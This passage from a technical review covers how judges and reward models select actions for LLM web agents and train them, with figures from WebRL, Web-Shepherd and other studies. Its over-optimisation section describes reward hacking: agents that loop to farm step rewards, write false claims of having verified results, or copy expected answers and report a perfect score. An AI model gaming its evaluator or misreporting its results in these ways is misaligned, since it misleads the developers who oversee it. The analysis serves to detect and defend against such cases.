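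GPT-4o would also have been a useful judge to compare. Judging all 165 tasks would have cost only about $370 at list prices, assuming one answer per action and ten steps per task. The closest published result is again in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, where GPT-4o completed 13 more tasks when it acted as its own judge. GPT-4o also completed 13 more tasks with Web-Shepherd as the judge, but from a much higher baseline.

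### Revising an action from written feedback

A judge that writes out its reasoning can also help the policy improve a single action, instead of choosing among five. In Kim and colleagues' refinement experiment, the policy proposed one action, and Web-Shepherd scored it. If the score was lower than the previous step's, the policy received Web-Shepherd's written comments and checklist verdicts, but not the score, and proposed a new action. The policy could revise the action up to twice, as long as the score kept rising. The agent then executed the version with the highest score.

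With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 26.7% with the smaller Web-Shepherd and to 27.9% with the larger one. These gains amount to five and seven tasks, so even the larger gain is less than one standard error. Using the same judge to choose among five actions added 18 completed tasks.

Some of the refinement gain may also have come from Web-Shepherd's scores rather than the feedback, because the agent used the scores to choose among up to three versions of an action. A control in which the policy tried again without comments would separate the two effects. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether a prompted judge's comments would have worked just as well. They note that earlier research found step-by-step feedback from models unhelpful or even harmful, so a small positive result is still interesting.

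### When a judge should overrule the policy

A prompted judge may do the most harm when it overrides a policy's correct choice. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, using gpt-oss-120b as both policy and judge. The policy proposed several actions at each step, and another prompted model grouped those that meant the same thing. The agent then selected an action either by majority vote or by having the judge choose.

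The table shows success rates on WebArena-Lite and on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web. A prompted Qwen model judged whether the agent succeeded on the live tasks.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| Five proposals, majority vote | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Five proposals, judge at every step | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Five proposals, judge at contested steps only (best setting) | 47.9% | 32.0% |

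On WebArena-Lite, using the judge at every step was barely better than counting votes. In one task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of the ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct, but the judge chose to click "Pantry Staples" and the attempt failed.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern across 495 attempts. The agent succeeded in 46.9% of attempts where the judge never overruled a large majority, compared with 35.0% of attempts where the judge did so at least once. Part of this difference could be due to task length, because a long, hard task gives the judge more chances to overrule the policy. But agents with a judge also did 4.4 points worse than agents that used majority voting on tasks where the proposals mostly agreed. They did four to six points better on tasks with more disagreement.

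Their solution is to use the judge only when the vote is close. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of votes for the two most popular actions, the program calculates

*U* = 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

and asks the judge only if *U* is above a threshold such as 0.5. If five proposals split four to one, *U* is 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the agent follows the majority. If they split three to two, *U* is 0.8 and the judge decides. The best live-website result used a similar rule with a different measure of disagreement.

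The 47.9% is probably too high. It is the best result from seven thresholds, and it seems to come from a single run, although the paper says that results on this test set are normally averages of three. All 56 success rates that Lee and colleagues list for different settings correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which would be very unlikely for averages of three runs. The mean over the seven thresholds is 45.6%, still about three points better than voting.

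Other models gained different amounts. Qwen3.5-122B had a success rate of 34.5% with either one proposal or majority voting, 35.8% with a judge at every step and 40.6% with a judge at contested steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a success rate of 42.2% with majority voting, 43.2% with a judge at every step and 44.0% with a judge at contested steps.

More judging didn't reliably improve the success rate. On WebArena-Lite, the rate rose to 44.6% with ten judges voting at every step, but fell to 42.0% with twenty. Another method, which repeatedly combined and revised the proposals using up to 80 model calls per step, reached only 43.6%.

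The votes also help explain why a much more accurate judge may lead to only a few more completed tasks. At about 40% of steps, all ten proposals were equivalent, so even a perfect judge could not have improved the choice. In these experiments, the judge was always the same model as the policy, but the rule might help a trained judge too, since Web-Shepherd also lowered GPT-4o's total on GitLab, where GPT-4o was already doing well.

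### Stronger policies

A better policy makes fewer mistakes for a judge to catch, so the gains should shrink as policies improve. The table compares five experiments. Its last column gives the net gain as a share of the tasks the agent failed without a judge, because an agent that already completes 87% of its tasks can't gain more than 13 percentage points.

| Policy and judge | Without a judge | With a judge | Share of failures removed |
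|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Web-Shepherd | 23.6% | 34.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, Web-Shepherd | 31.5% | 39.4% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted at contested steps | 38.8% | 45.6% | 11% |
| GPT-4o in *WebOperator*, prompted | 53.5% | 54.8% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b on GoBrowse, prompted at contested steps | 86.9% | 90.4% | 27% |

The gains in points tend to shrink as the starting success rate rises, but the share of failures removed shows no clear trend. Web-Shepherd's gain was three points smaller with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GoBrowse is a set of 341 shorter and easier web tasks, so its high starting success rate reflects the tasks more than the policy. Outside the web, having a prompted model compare ten finished attempts removed about a fifth of a GPT-5 agent's failures on OSWorld.

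The weakest result in the table, from *WebOperator*, may show that a judge adds little when an agent's other software is already good. The plain GPT-4o agent completed 74 of 155 tasks. Its developers then added rules that block impossible actions, such as clicking a disabled button or going back from the first page, and asked the policy to try again when it proposed one. This raised the total to 83 without any judge. Next, the agent proposed up to three actions at each step, and a prompted GPT-4o scored them against a checklist. The total fell to 82, then rose to 85 after the developers merged duplicate actions and varied the policy's prompts. This final version completed two more tasks than the version with rules and no judge, but generated about three times as many actions. In a simpler agent, some of a judge's benefit may come from rejecting actions that a few rules could have caught.

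The full *WebOperator* system completed more tasks when it was allowed more steps. It completed 24.4% of all 812 WebArena tasks with a limit of five steps, 42.7% with ten, 48.4% with fifteen and 54.6% with twenty. Many tasks take more than five steps even without a mistake, so much of the early improvement probably doesn't come from search. But the agent went back to an earlier page at least once in about 40% of its successful attempts, so the ability to backtrack does seem to matter.

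Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a policy stronger than GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether a small trained judge would still help today's best agents. An 8-billion-parameter judge might even make them worse if it overruled a much more capable policy. Training the policy itself is another option. In *DynaWeb* (2026), a trained 8-billion-parameter agent had a higher average success rate on WebArena than an agent of the same size that predicted the results of its actions while it ran.

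## Evaluators as a training signal

An agent that consults a judge at every step has to run the judge on every task. A developer can instead use the judge's verdicts to update the policy's weights during training, so that the finished agent can run without the judge. But the judge has to be more reliable when used for training, because the policy changes in whatever way raises its scores.

### How a verdict changes the policy

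The simplest method is filtering. The developer runs an agent on many tasks, keeps the attempts that a judge calls successful, and trains a policy to imitate them. The agent can be a different, much larger model than the policy.

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, and after each update it makes new ones. In the basic version, an attempt with reward *R* changes the weights in proportion to

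*R* × ∇ log *P*(the actions taken),

where the second factor is the direction that makes those actions more likely. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, failed attempts have no effect and the policy simply imitates its own successes. *WebGym* (2026) describes its method as equivalent to this kind of repeated filtering. It raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter agent on its test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

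Many newer systems use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, much as WebArbiter's training did with its seven answers per pair. This lets the policy learn from failures too, but a weak initial policy whose attempts all fail makes no progress. *OpenWebRL* therefore first trains its policy to imitate a small set of attempts by a stronger model. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) also stress the importance of this warm-up.

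### Credit for single steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps trying to add the cheapest blue kettle rated at least four stars to a wish list. At step 12 it picks a kettle with three stars, so the attempt fails. If training uses only the outcome, it makes all 20 actions less likely, including the 11 good ones before the mistake. A process reward model can credit those 11 steps and penalize only step 12.

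Outcome rewards eventually distinguish good steps from bad ones, because good steps appear in more successful attempts, but this can take many attempts. If choosing one action over another raises the chance of success from 20% to 25%, a developer would need about 550 attempts with each action for the difference to reach two standard errors. A reliable step judge could show which action is better in a single attempt.

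Outcomes can also supply some of this information without a step judge. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO gives credit to parts of an attempt whenever several attempts begin the same way. Suppose four attempts share their first five steps, then two click on A and succeed while two click on B and fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the shared steps receive +0.5 twice and −0.5 twice. These cancel out, leaving a net effect only on the choice between A and B.

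A step reward isn't always worth adding. *InfoAgent* (2025) tried giving an information-seeking agent a bonus for partial progress in failed attempts, and suggests that rewarding correct answers was enough to teach most of the skills the fairly simple tasks required.

Badly designed step rewards can teach an agent to repeat actions without finishing the task. Suppose the task is to filter for four-star kettles and add one to a list. A judge gives 0.2 whenever an action seems to complete an item on a four-item checklist, and finishing the task earns another 1. An agent that does the task properly earns 4 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.8. An agent that spends 20 steps switching the filter on and off earns 0.2 each of the ten times it switches the filter on, for a total of 2.0, without adding a kettle to the list. Training would therefore teach the agent to keep clicking on the filter.

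A better design rewards the change in progress. If *P*ₜ is the judge's estimate of progress after step *t*, the reward for the next step is *P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ. Over a whole attempt of *n* steps, everything in between cancels:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) + (*P*₂ − *P*₁) + … + (*P*ₙ − *P*ₙ₋₁) = *P*ₙ − *P*₀.

An agent gains no net reward by repeatedly switching the filter on and off, because switching it on adds 0.2 and switching it off subtracts 0.2. This works only if the judge scores switching the filter off as lost progress. Web-Shepherd might not do so, because it sometimes failed to account for the effects of earlier actions.

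*TGPO* (2025) discourages loops more directly, with a penalty of 1 when an agent returns to an earlier state. It also gives a reward for efficiency, equal to the length of the shortest route divided by the steps taken so far plus the estimated steps remaining. If the shortest route has 10 steps, an agent that has taken 6 and has an estimated 8 left gets 10/14, or 0.71. The penalty could also discourage sensible behaviour, such as going back to a list of orders after opening the wrong order while looking for a shampoo purchase.

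### WebRL's trained reward model

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model and used its judgments to train agents for WebArena. The model reads the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the last page. The attempt earns 1 if the model assigns "YES" a higher probability than "NO" as the next word, and 0 otherwise.

The labels came from programmed checks rather than a larger model's judgments. WebArena-Lite has about 1,000 training tasks. Qi and colleagues reworded them, swapped details such as place and product names, adjusted the checks to match, and added WebArena tasks that are not in the test set. They then collected 12,200 attempts from several agents, including some trained with WebRL. The table shows the accuracy of the trained model and three prompted judges.

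| Judge | Attempts at the WebArena-Lite test tasks | 100 attempts labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 8 billion | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, same input | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a page description | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V | 71.2% | 70.5% |

The official checks supplied the labels for the test tasks, which favours the trained model because it learned from checks of the same kind, strictness included. The human labels make for a fairer test, but there the lead over the best prompted judge is six points, about one standard error for 100 attempts. (None of the figures in that column is a whole percentage, so they can't come from a single verdict on each of exactly 100 attempts.)

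Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a judge works as a reward, because it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Before reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues' Llama agent completed 20.6% of the test tasks. A judge that rejected every attempt would have been right 79.4% of the time, but the agent would have learned nothing from it. Qi and colleagues don't report precision or recall.

The agent trained in eight phases, each with 500 new tasks. GPT-4o wrote the tasks, starting from ones the agent had failed, and removed any that were impossible on the sites. A value network, which estimates the chance of success from a given page, helped select tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

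The value network also spreads the final reward over the steps. It learns from the reward model's verdicts, so nobody has to label single steps. Apart from a discount for later rewards, the credit for an action that leads from page *s* to page *s*′ in the middle of an attempt is

*A* = 0.5 × [*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)] + 0.5 × [*R* − *V*(*s*)],

where *V* is the network's estimate and *R* is the final reward. Take a failed attempt, so that *R* = 0. A good step that raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05. A bad step that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 gets −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45. Training barely discourages the good step and strongly discourages the bad one.

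The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, where the official checks decided whether the agent had succeeded.

| Training | Success rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8 |
| Imitating human-labelled demonstrations | 20.6% | 34 |
| Imitation, then filtering | 23.0% | 38 |
| Imitation, then DigiRL (another reinforcement-learning method) | 30.3% | 50 |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 42.4% | 70 |

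The abstract gives an increase from 4.8% to 42.4%, or 62 additional tasks, but imitation alone accounts for 26 of them. Reinforcement learning added the other 36. It also helped larger models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 23.0% after imitation to 49.1% after reinforcement learning.

Filtering did much worse than WebRL, but it used only attempts from WebRL's first phase, while WebRL had eight phases of new tasks, so part of the difference is due to more practice. Agents trained by imitation or filtering also tended to repeat actions such as scrolling down, and WebRL's agent got stuck this way less often.

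None of these comparisons isolates the reward model's effect. Qi and colleagues didn't repeat the training with a prompted judge supplying the rewards, so it isn't clear how many of the 36 tasks depended on using a trained judge. WebRL does show that an 8-billion-parameter judge with about 80% accuracy can be good enough to double an agent's success rate.

### A value model that learns from its own search

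WebRL needed programmed checks for its labels. Mendes and Ritter (2025) trained a judge without labels in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*. They used WebShop, the simulated shop where an agent has to buy an item that matches a description.

The method, self-taught lookahead, relies on the fact that a page is easier to judge after seeing where it leads. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters first scores pages during a tree search. The program then gives each page a new target score based on the best page reachable from it:

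*y*(*s*) = *γ* × max *V*(*s*′),

where *s*′ ranges over the next pages and *γ* is a discount factor. Suppose a page of search results leads to three products that the model scores 4, 8 and 2. With *γ* = 1, the new target for the search page is 8, whatever the model first thought of it.

Llama also learns to write the action that led to the best page, a description of that page, and the reason for its score. When it judges a new page, it writes a prediction of the best next step before giving a score. Fifty tasks produced nearly 1,500 training examples, and training ran on a single GPU.

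The table shows success rates on 500 test tasks. Each agent always took the action with the highest score and had three attempts per task. A task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

| Value model | GPT-3.5 as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, untrained | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.6% | 40.8% |
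| Llama, 8 billion, self-taught | 36.6% | 40.6% |

Self-training raised the small model to GPT-4o's level when GPT-4o was the policy, and to four points below that level when GPT-3.5 was the policy. The explanations seem to matter. In a smaller test, the model trained on the new scores alone completed 34% of tasks, compared with 30% for the untrained model and 42% for the model trained with the full method. But these percentages are consistent with a test of only 50 tasks, in which case the explanations and page descriptions together would have added about four completed tasks.

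With GPT-3.5 as the policy, the agent cost about a tenth as much to run with the self-taught judge as with GPT-4o. The abstract also reports a 20% improvement over LATS, an earlier tree-search method, at 1/37 of the cost. The saving is large, but the improvement is from 19 to 23 tasks out of 50. LATS also had access to the true reward during its search and had to click "Buy Now" to get it, which would be unacceptable in a real shop.

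Mendes and Ritter trained only the judge, so no policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Those mistakes still built up when they trained the judge on its own scores a second time. Success fell to 26.0%, about the same as the untrained model's rate, because the model now had to predict two steps ahead and the second predicted step often didn't match the real site.

### Training with prompted judges

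Several recent training projects use prompted judges, mainly because most web tasks have no programmed check. *Weblica* (2026) uses GPT-4o to reward finished attempts in reinforcement learning and reports 88% agreement between the judge and people. A prompted judge also filtered *Weblica*'s initial training data, leaving 51,700 successful attempts. *OpenWebRL* uses GPT-4.1 similarly.

In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) used only filtering of training data, without reinforcement learning. A Gemini agent attempted tasks on live sites, and they kept the attempts that He and colleagues' WebVoyager judge labeled successful. These 70,000 attempts make up 35% of the training mix. Another 35,000 came from a team of agents in which GPT-4o checked every subgoal against the last five screenshots. The rest includes human demonstrations and 16,000 automatically generated routes through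 websites, which a program could verify by comparing URLs.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent completed 78.2% of the WebVoyager tasks and 35.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, with one attempt per task. The WebVoyager score may be inflated, because the same judge that filtered the training data normally scores that benchmark. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of failure, the agent will learn that behaviour and the test will count it as a success.

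A judge's precision rises with the agent's success rate, so filtering requires less accuracy from the judge when a strong agent makes the attempts. Gupta and colleagues could use a fairly simple judge partly because the Gemini agent was already good. A weak policy learning from its own attempts needs a much more precise judge.

The choice of judging method also matters. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed a judge for attempts at desktop computer tasks, and compared WebJudge with ZeroGUI, which takes a vote among several verdicts. Experts checked both methods' verdicts on attempts at 500 tasks. WebJudge was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 76.6% for ZeroGUI, and had an F1 score of 77.3%, compared with 66.5%.

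The difference in precision is much larger than these figures show. If there was one attempt per task and F1 is calculated for successes, only the following counts fit all four numbers.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts (of 500) | Successes approved | Failures approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 50 | 85 | 0–19 | 82–100% |
| ZeroGUI | 117 | 116 | 98–117 | 50–54% |

ZeroGUI found more of the successes, but about half of the attempts it approved were failures. An agent trained on the approved attempts would have learned many wrong behaviors. The measured accuracy of both judges may be slightly too high, because the experts saw the judges' verdicts before giving their own.

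Bu and colleagues built their outcome judge on WebJudge and added two judges for single steps. One assesses whether an action is a sensible plan, and the other compares the screenshots before and after the action to assess whether it worked. Their verdicts matched human judgments on 88.7% and 90.6% of steps, respectively. The step judges make it possible to drop the mistakes from a successful attempt and keep the good steps from a failed one. In the kettle example, the first 11 steps would stay in the training data.

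Agents made 68 attempts per task, many starting from a point where an earlier attempt had gone wrong, so the data included recoveries. Training on 800,000 of their steps produced a 32-billion-parameter agent that completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks, up from 3.9% before training. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 steps, the agents' data gave a success rate of 21.4%, compared with 16.1% for human recordings. The human recordings contained different mistakes and corrections, so the judges don't account for the whole difference, but they were clearly good enough to produce useful data.

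### Reward over-optimisation

Filtering limits the risk that a policy will learn to get high scores from the evaluator without doing the task, because the policy only imitates attempts already collected. In reinforcement learning, the policy can try new behavior that the evaluator wrongly rewards, then repeat it more often in the next round.

Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd's score at the last step of an attempt correlated with success, while GPT-4o-mini's did not. This is a good sign for Web-Shepherd, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used their judges for reinforcement learning. A correlation measured on one policy's attempts is weak evidence of how a judge would score tricks that the policy rarely uses.

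Suppose a judge approves 90% of real successes and 10% of ordinary failures, but approves every failure in which the agent falsely writes that it has checked the result. The table shows what could happen to 100 attempts as the policy learns to make this false claim.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 30 | 20 |
| Ordinary failures | 69 | 20 |
| Failures with a false claim | 1 | 60 |
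| Approved by the judge | 35 | 80 |
| Correlation between verdict and success | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The judge's approval rate more than doubles while the agent gets worse. The original correlation does not indicate this problem, because fixing the flaw completely would have raised the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.77.

Real judges have flaws of this kind. A false note saying that someone had verified an answer often misled the small decision model Kev-4B, and judges of web attempts sometimes accepted an agent's claim that it had opened the right product.

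*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines what happens when a policy trained on mathematics problems can exploit its judge's flaws. A language model's verdict was the only reward, and a separate answer key showed when the judge had accepted a wrong answer. A trick counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. The judge with 1.5 billion parameters was the most vulnerable of those tested.

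A policy has to come across a flaw in its judge before it can learn to exploit it. One experiment used a judge deliberately built to accept any answer written outside the usual box for final answers. One policy began to exploit this after 150 training steps, when about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another policy, which hadn't been primed to write such answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A judge that looks safe with one policy can therefore fail with another that behaves slightly differently.

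WebRL is mildly reassuring about training agents against a learned evaluator. The agent's success rate on the official checks doubled over eight phases of training against a small reward model, so it must have learned more than how to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward model had also been trained on attempts by WebRL agents, which should have made it harder to exploit. In each phase, Qi and colleagues limited how far the policy could move from its previous version and kept training it on past successes. Without either safeguard, the agent did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. They attribute this to overfitting and forgetting, not to exploitation of the reward model.

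A live site has no official check that would reveal the problem. A developer could have people mark a sample of attempts during training, or use a second judge that plays no part in the reward. If the first judge's approval rate climbs while the other measure stays flat, the policy has probably found a flaw in that judge.

Impossible tasks can also expose false successes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that improved their own instructions based on test scores. Some found and copied the expected answers, then reported passing all 47 cases in a contract-analysis set. The perfect score exposed the copying because one case was accidentally impossible to pass. In a clean environment, the same instructions scored 68.1%. A web agent's developer could add tasks such as buying a product that the shop doesn't sell, and check whether the evaluator approves any attempts that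 claim success.

Developers can usually fix a flaw faster in a prompted judge than in a trained reward model. They can add a line to the prompt or switch models the same day, while a trained reward model needs new labelled examples of the trick and another round of training. Prompted judges also tend to be larger, which may make them harder to fool. But a small frozen judge is weak because of its size and lack of updates, so a developer could improve it by using a larger model and continuing to train it. Qi and colleagues' use of attempts from their own agents shows how a developer could keep a trained judge up to date.

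A revised prompt can also overfit to the examples used to revise it. In the same study of self-improving agents, researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until its verdicts matched human judgments on 80% of a set of 15 software projects. With the same prompt, agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. A developer should therefore test a revised prompt on attempts that were not used to revise it.
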